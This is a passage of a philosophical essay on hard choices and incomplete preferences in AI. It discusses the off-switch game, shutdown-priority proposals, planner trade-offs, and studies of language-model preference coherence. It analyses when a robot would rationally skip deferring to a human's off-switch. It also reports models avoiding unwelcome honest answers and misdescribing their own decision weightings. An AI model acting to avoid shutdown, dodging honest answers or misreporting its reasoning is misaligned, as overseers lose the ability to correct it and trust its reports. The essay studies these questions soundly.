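The difference matters in artificial intelligence because some researchers want machines to be uncertain about their objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what her utility function is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

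If the human knows U and acts rationally, she will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides by itself, it has to make the same choice whatever U is, so it can expect at most max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −5, and the robot is 60 per cent sure that it is worth 10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human would prevent the bad outcome. As the robot becomes more certain, it gains less from deferring:

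| Probability that U is 10 | Deciding alone | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. But when the robot has nothing left to learn, it gains nothing by asking. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking reduces utility at all, a robot without uncertainty will never defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

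Deferring to the human is useful only because her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice. The value of deferring also depends on how often she makes mistakes. Suppose she decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent certainty, deferring is still worth 5.2, compared with 4 for acting alone. At 90 per cent, deferring is worth 8.05 and acting alone is worth 8.5, so the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the right result. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

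Nothing in the game is unsettled in the sense that concerns Buchanan. The human has a complete utility function, though she can't write it down, and the robot has the fixed goal of maximising it. The robot defers only because it lacks information that she has.

### When the human's own preferences are incomplete

Benavoli and colleagues argue that uncertainty isn't enough. In their version of the game, a person tells a robot some of her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate her utilities. It then compares a new act with what she would have done anyway, and either acts, does nothing or defers to her. They assume that the robot's only aim is to satisfy her preferences, that it maximises expected utility, and that it updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. For their main results, they also assume that she reports her preferences honestly.

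If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, but if she sometimes does, a robot without uncertainty will never find it best to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reached the same conclusion. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfectly reported preferences. A robot that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, but robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

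Benavoli and colleagues' new argument concerns people who can't rank their options. Companies often train language models by showing people two answers and making them say which is better, even if they can't compare them. The researchers suppose that a person in this position combines her utility functions using a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

If Vera answered in this way, she would favour the practice over the £41,000 post when she gave the first function a weight above about 0.52, and the post when she gave it less. If the weight varied around 0.5, she would often contradict herself. But she would always prefer £41,000 to £40,000 for the same post, because both functions rank the higher salary above the lower one. A robot that assumed she had a single function would mistake her changes of mind for errors. If it were also certain of its estimate of that function,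 it would conclude that it should act without consulting her.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. In a test with simulated data, their program recovered the general form of two hidden functions from 100 choices. They also prove that if a person has several utility functions and makes no mistakes, no alternative to deferring to that person is better according to all of them.

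This result shows only that deferring isn't ruled out. When the options are incomparable, other acts may not be ruled out either, and Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then remains undecided. The argument about forced answers depends on how people give them. If Vera kept to her first decision, as Williams recommends, she wouldn't contradict herself and the robot wouldn't take her for an unreliable judge. The argument still shows that a robot can misunderstand a sensible person by assuming that her preferences are complete.

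Their third requirement is that obeying an instruction to shut down must take priority over every other task. A large bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because if obeying were worth 100 and each task 30, a robot with four tasks to finish would do better to disobey. They propose that the robot first compare options by whether each one obeys the instruction, and consider its tasks only to break ties. The robot would treat the person's other preferences as uncertain and possibly incomplete, but its ranking of obedience over disobedience would be settled from the start.

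Benavoli and colleagues don't claim to have solved AI safety. They acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world, and they haven't yet worked out how to build the strict priority for shutdown into a real system.

### Which model fits Buchanan and Chang?

Buchanan said that no computer could work out his utility function because there isn't one. Kreps's model and the off-switch game don't fit this claim, because in both the functions exist and someone doesn't know them. A set of functions comes closer to what he meant, since Vera has no single function until she makes further choices.

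But someone could define a set of utility functions just as fully in advance as a single function. A computer could store both of Vera's functions and report that she may take either the practice or the £41,000 post. Buchanan also thought that education can turn a person into someone they could not have foreseen. If Vera could acquire values that neither function represents, the set would leave out part of what is open to her.

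A set of utility functions fits Raz's view better. His eligible options are those that no other option beats on every function in the set, and he thinks the will then simply chooses one of them.

Chang would say that the set leaves out what matters most about hard choices. In a passage that Wang quotes, she writes that some AI designs make room for uncertainty, incompleteness and indeterminacy, but that "hard choices are a distinct phenomenon". *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* describes a "standard view" on which one thing can only be better than another, worse or equally good. Chang thinks parity is a fourth way in which two things can compare. Each function in the set uses only the three standard comparisons, so the set represents parity as a disagreement between them.

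Hájek and Rabinowicz's interpretation preserves part of Chang's view, because it allows Vera to prefer either job. But it doesn't distinguish committing to research from drifting into it, since Vera could end up with the same permissible ranking either way. For Chang, committing gives Vera a reason she didn't have before. We could represent the result by removing the first function from the set, but we would still have to explain why Vera now has more reason to go to the university.

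## Where the comparison with artificial systems holds and where it fails

Buchanan thought a computer could make all his choices for him if he already knew what he wanted. The machines closest to his picture optimise a function their designers wrote down, as a self-driving car's path planner does. The planner's standard of value is settled, and engineers can read it in the code. Wang argues that agents of this kind have two problems with hard choices. They can't tell unranked options from equal ones, which he calls the Identification Problem. They also can't come to prefer one option by revising their own objectives, which he calls the Resolution Problem.

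### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can stop until the road is empty, follow the cyclist, or overtake. Suppose too that its planner considers only risk and delay, with lower scores being better:

| Option | Risk | Delay | Cost with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Cost with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 60 | 18.7 | 30.5 |
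| Follow | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Overtake | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Each cost is the weighted sum of risk and delay. With the first pair of weights the planner follows the cyclist, and with the second it overtakes. If the engineers set the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, following and overtaking both have a cost of 3.6. This is a tie rather than a hard choice, because a slight improvement to one option settles it. If the delay from following drops from 6 to 5.9, its cost falls to 3.56 and the planner follows. A weighted sum gives every option a single number, so any two options are either tied or one has a lower cost.

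Pareto optimisation uses no weights. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that remain form the Pareto front. All three of the car's options are on the front, because none beats another on both risk and delay. The front includes stopping, which almost any driver would reject, and two options that a thoughtful driver might be unable to rank. It would also include two different options that were exactly tied.

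A front can still narrow down the options. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for offering donated livers to patients in the United States. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency, minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but the longer journey can damage the organ. The researchers compared the rules on deaths, regional differences and transport distances, identified those on the front, and left policymakers to make the hard choice among them. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, an algorithm can rank the patients whenever a liver arrives.

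Wang gives three reasons to care about the Identification Problem. First, experts might all agree that fairness and efficiency matter and that no exact exchange rate between them is correct. A machine with one exact rate would treat as settled a question they all consider open. Second, machines that learn from people's choices get misleading data, because someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it to Barcelona, picked it arbitrarily, or talked herself into preferring it. Third, people would distrust a student who found Sartre's dilemma easy, and might distrust a machine for the same reason. The third reason is the weakest because, as Wang points out, people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to find any of them hard. He thinks the problem grows, however, as machines become more general and people supervise them less.

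### Reward models that have to agree

As a remedy, Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. Each model's ranking serves as one of Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings, so the agent prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher.

If the table's two pairs of weights formed an ensemble, neither would rank stopping first, but one would rank following first and the other overtaking. Reducing the delay caused by following to 5.9 wouldn't change this, because the delay would have to fall below 5 before both ranked following first. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which a single weighted sum can't do.

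The ensemble is less good at recognising ties. With these two pairs of weights, two options can tie on both models only if they have the same risk and the same delay. The ensemble would classify any other tie as a hard choice or a preference. That may be acceptable, since people rarely find very different options exactly equal. Most drivers also have no boundary in mind as sharp as the one at 5, and someone still has to decide which weights are permissible. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and doesn't try to build it. Benavoli and colleagues' program, which recovered two hidden utility functions from simulated choices, suggests that parts of it are feasible.

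After the ensemble classifies a choice as hard, the car still has to act. It could choose at random, or delete the second pair of weights and follow the cyclist. Wang wouldn't count either as resolving the choice, because the agent wouldn't have changed through deliberation. Sartre's student would have remade himself if he had resolved his choice by deliberating, but not if he had tossed a coin.

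### Goodman's hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argued that Chang's theory implies machines can't resolve hard choices. Every machine-learning system, he argued, needs an objective function that reduces success to one number, and such numbers can't represent two options as on a par. He added that a machine can't learn everything people value by watching them, because people create some of their reasons when they choose.

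Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and should treat men and women fairly. One definition of fairness requires that if the algorithm gives some women and some men a 70 per cent chance of being good candidates, 70 per cent of each group are. Another requires it to recommend the same share of good female candidates as of good male candidates. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three basic conditions behind many of them generally cannot all be met at once. Goodman concludes that people have to commit to one conception of fairness before they can build it into a machine.

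The incompatibility shows that designers must give something up, but not that the definitions are on a par. One might be better for hiring and another for sentencing. Goodman also infers too much about what a finished system can do from how engineers train it. During training, an objective function has to rank only candidate versions of the system, not the options that the chosen version will later face. Engineers could train each member of Wang's ensemble with an ordinary objective function, and the ensemble would still leave some options unranked.

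### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make choices for people and wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is merely uncertain, but in a hard choice it should "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang).

Chang doesn't think a good prediction of the person's decision could replace that input. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued in February 2025 that a machine might predict how someone would commit, but that human and machine values would drift apart unless the person actually committed. In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, she compares relying on AI to letting well-meaning parents choose your career, spouse and city. Even if none of their choices were bad, you would become the person they wanted.

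The proposal is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and has a grant from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. In one application, a recruitment system flags a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. Its answer also changes how the algorithm handles later cases. The team is also developing a prototype app that uses a language model to help people think through hard choices. *The Parity Model* gives no test results. Chang told Cherwell that redesigning AI in this way would be expensive.

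Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means, or explain why a machine has to recognise hard choices when older software never did. He adds that stopping to ask would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous. The liver example suggests a partial answer to this last objection, because people can sometimes settle a trade-off in advance and let a machine apply it.

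Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, while no AI system responds to reasons. This objection weakens Chang's proposal less than it weakens the idea of a machine that commits. A recruitment system that doesn't respond to reasons could still learn which pairs of candidates a careful committee would find hard to rank. Wang thinks such training is possible in principle, but doubts that enough people could reliably tell unranked options from ties to provide the data.

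### Could a robot commit itself?

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that machines can't create reasons by committing. They compare a commitment to a promise or a decision made at a meeting, which creates a reason only if the people who make it have the authority to do so. A robot may take one route instead of another, but they hold that it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others ought to respect, so its taking that route gives nobody a new reason.

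They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. Suppose two delivery routes, P and R, are on a par, and the designers program the robot always to prefer P. This removes the hard choice between them, but if R becomes slightly quicker, the robot may face a new one between P and the improved R. Designers may also lack the right kind of authority. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine can affect an election's result without exercising the voters' authority to decide it. The robot's user could make each decision by phone, but the robot would then be less autonomous.

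The problem of new cases also arises for people, since a person who commits to P may come across an improved R, as Laitinen and Sahlgren acknowledge. Their point about authority doesn't always apply, because policymakers can have the authority to choose a rule for allocating livers before any particular liver arrives. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that robots have no will or autonomy of the relevant kind, which they mostly take for granted. That claim is easy to accept for a delivery robot, but anyone who thinks a more sophisticated machine could deserve respect for its will or autonomy will want an argument for it.

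The paper ends with the question of whether a robot could treat both routes as good enough, toss a coin and move on. Raz might think that people do much the same, but on Chang's view the robot would be missing the most important part of choosing.

### What training leaves behind

A chess program scores possible moves whenever it plays, but a language model doesn't use an explicit utility function when it answers. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, first to make it better at predicting text and later to make its answers score higher with people or other programs. The finished model produces text from the prompt and those numbers, without calculating the scores used to train it.

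A model trained on a single numerical objective may still have no single ranking of its options. What the model ends up favouring may also differ from that objective, just as a pupil whose teachers rewarded high marks may come to love chemistry and care little about marks.

Wang doubts that language models choose at all. A model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona won't enjoy the seafood or save any money, and he thinks it only plays the role of a decision-maker by predicting text. This is plausible for holiday advice, but less so for an agent that has to do the task it selects.

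Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices of this second kind. For example, a model could choose between alphabetizing a short list of words and one twice as long, and then had to do the task it chose. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks such as sorting than for creative ones such as writing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since companies often reward models for doing tedious work. But they had no access to the models' pretrained versions, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from.

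### Do their choices fit one ranking?

The best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each choice were made by coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models were also more decisive, which the researchers treat as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete.

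However, the prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so the models couldn't say that neither was better. A model can choose every time without having ranked the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), most models had almost perfectly complete preferences by the study's measure, yet many failed to treat two identical portfolios alike, and the open-weight models usually leaned towards the first option.

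Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (correlation −0.67). For choices between professional tasks, the correlation shrank to a statistically insignificant −0.25 after they excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a tougher test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and the same 30 rivals, 20 times each. A more attractive version should win at least as often against a given rival as a less attractive one. On average, models kept to this order through all seven versions in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Yet when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the more attractive one 97.3 per cent of the time.

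This is close to the small-improvement test, but the failures don't show that the options were unranked. If Vera can't rank the practice and the university, a slightly higher salary at the university may not make her prefer it, but it shouldn't make the university less attractive. In these experiments, an improvement sometimes made a model choose an option less often. Some of these drops could be due to chance if the model was merely picking. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually made the same choice nearly every time in a given comparison, so chance is probably not the main cause.

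The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. Among models that reasoned before answering, the average was 89 per cent for outcomes about life and species, but 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the texts they learned from.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They tested each model on 12 sets of comparisons, for a total of 60 sets. In 36 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's choices in a weak sense: in every comparison, the model was at least as likely to follow the ranking as to go against it. The model followed the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in every comparison in only 8 sets. The 60 sets formed 30 pairs, and the two sets in each pair differed only in which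 option came first. Changing the order changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 pairs.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have clear and very similar rankings. But for three of them, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set of answers. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers to differently worded and ordered questions, so averaging may account for some of the coherence they found. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, which may have made the models look less coherent than they can be.

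*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model may draw on several rankings. When one model had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across seven models, a single ranking with random errors couldn't explain the pattern of choices, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better.

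This differs from Wang's ensemble, in which the agent can tell that a choice is hard when its rankings disagree. In a mixture, one ranking produces each answer, so each answer looks decisive and the disagreement shows only when questions are repeated. Several rankings also don't always mean several value systems. Fitting one model's answers about which American cities had larger populations took the equivalent of almost five rankings, even though that question has correct answers. Wasson and colleagues, who tested different models, found that a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of their 60 sets.

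Goodman called inconsistency "a mark of agency". If inconsistency were enough for agency, models that change their answer when two options swap places would already be agents. The experiments show that many models lack the stable, complete ranking Buchanan had in mind, but they don't show that the models recognise options as unranked. A better test would allow the answer that neither option is better and, when a model gives it, improve one option slightly, as Messerli and Reuter did with people. That answer might still reflect uncertainty about which option is better, whether it comes from a model or a person.

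### Who set the trade-offs

Engineers decided how much risk the driving planner should accept to save a second. A human driver's view of that trade-off seems to be her own, but it came from her genes, her parents, a driving instructor and perhaps a near miss, few of which she chose.

Wang replies that although people's surroundings influence them, people don't usually revise their ends to serve the purposes of some higher authority, whereas systems that modify themselves do so under rules that people designed for their own purposes. This difference is real, but people's ends have outside causes too. If parents raise a child to take over the family business and she grows up wanting to run it, she can still choose to do so.

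Control over the standard once it is in place matters more. The daughter can question what her parents wanted, and if she rejects it, they can't directly change her values back. Engineers can change the planner's weights, and the planner has no way to consider whether they should. Vera's neuroscientist had similar power over her values, which is one reason his interference seems worse than an ordinary upbringing.

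Language models differ from the planner in this respect. If Wang, Lobanova and colleagues are right, nobody decided that the models should dislike tedious work. Companies can retrain a model, but they don't always know in advance which preferences the training will produce. Some of a model's preferences therefore arise more like a person's tastes do, though this doesn't give the model a person's independence.

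### Changing objectives from the inside

Wang claims that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives as people change their desires. He says this would be hard to prove, so he relies on what experts know. The claim is clearly true of the driving planner, since planning a path doesn't change the weights.

The comparison is harder to assess for agents built on language models. A model's weights normally change only during training, but its choices also depend on the text in front of it, including text it has just written. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, reasoning before answering raised the coherence score of GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but the score of GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

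Some agents can also save notes that they read in later sessions. Suppose an agent can't rank two ways of organising a program, one easier to read and the other faster. After some reasoning, it writes a note that readability matters more. It follows the note for months, consistently favouring the more readable option without being retrained. From the outside, this looks much like resolving a hard choice.

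There are two less impressive explanations. The agent's training may already have implied that readability mattered more, so the agent only discovered what it favoured. Or a random draw between possible next words may have decided the matter, in which case the agent picked and then kept to its pick, as Williams recommends. Ajayi and colleagues favour something like the first explanation for the effects of reasoning. Reasoning helped least on the subjects where models were least coherent, so they think it brings out values that are already there.

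The same doubts arise about people, because Vera may discover what she already valued or be swayed by something arbitrary. A fair test would first establish that a model couldn't rank two options, then let it deliberate without new information, and then check whether it kept any new preference in other settings. None of these experiments took all three steps. Wang's claim is therefore well supported for planners but unproven for language-model agents.

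The fact that people designed an agent's learning rules doesn't settle the question either. A student who learns from a philosophy teacher how to question her values still does the questioning herself.

### Whether the stated reasons did the work

When Vera explains why she took a job, we usually assume that her explanation at least partly reflects her actual reasons. A language model can also write a sensible explanation of its decisions, but that explanation may be a poor guide to how the model made them.

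Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical cases. They asked models how likely it was that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they inferred how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Setting deferral aside, a model that weighed a missed illness five times as heavily as a false alarm should diagnose the disease whenever its probability was above one in six. The researchers then asked the models to state the weighting they used. All the models struggled to describe the weighting that best explained their decisions, and to adopt a different one when told to.

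Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven models' preferences between outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of their writing. Rankings fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of their other choices between outcomes. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

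If Vera said that she cared most about animals but never did anything more for their sake, we would doubt that she cared. The models' rankings may likewise describe how they answer one type of question and little else. But the test covered only the quality of their writing, so their preferences might still affect other behaviour, such as which tasks they take on.

People also misunderstand their own motives. The participants who heard the annoying sound would probably not have mentioned their social security numbers when explaining their prices. A person's stated deliberation can be as wrong as a model's, and we would need to give doctors Yamin and colleagues' test to know which is usually more accurate. Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can ask them the same question hundreds of times from the same starting point, much as van Inwagen imagined God replaying the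 universe, and see which changes alter the answer.

### Responsibility and risk

Wang sees three possible responses when a machine recognises a hard choice: it can hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or resolve the choice itself. Handing it over may suit a hiring committee but not a car with half a second to react. Picking at random is quick, uses few resources, and may be fair.

Wang thinks random picking partly releases an agent from accountability because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and what it does. He argues that AI agents must be able to resolve hard choices if they can be accountable for them at all. He calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem sceptical that AI agents can be accountable. The argument overstates how far chance releases an agent from accountability. A hospital that drew lots between two patients would still have to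 justify drawing lots, just as the man in Kane's example can't blame chance when the glass table breaks.

An agent that revised its objectives for reasons would still be a better candidate for responsibility than the driving planner. If the planner passes cyclists too closely, the engineers have to explain why they gave risk so little weight. If an agent had considered the matter and lowered the weight itself, its reasons would be part of the explanation, though the engineers would still have to explain why they let it do this. By Wolf's test, the agent would also need to be able to recognise good reasons and act on them, and Wang denies that any known AI can.

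The same ability would make the agent harder to control. Engineers test a system to learn how it will behave later, and their results may no longer apply once it changes its objectives. Wang points out that an agent needs only limited freedom to resolve a hard choice. The car, for example, might be allowed to vary the weight on risk only between 0.5 and 0.7. He worries that such limits could be hard to set and that changing objectives would make decisions harder to explain. Some trade-offs may also be up to the people they affect, even if a machine could make them well.

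Fixed objectives also carry risks. If the engineers gave risk too little weight, a planner that can't revise its objectives will keep passing cyclists too closely until someone corrects it. A model can also be unpredictable even when its internal numbers stay the same. Some current models change their answers when two options swap places, and Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can't trust an agent if its choices in one situation reveal nothing about what it would do in another.

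Chang's recruitment system would avoid some of these dangers by letting the committee's decisions change the algorithm. The system's standard could develop over time, and the committee would remain answerable for each change. But the committee would be resolving the hard choices, not the system, and waiting for a committee would take far too long for a self-driving car behind a cyclist.
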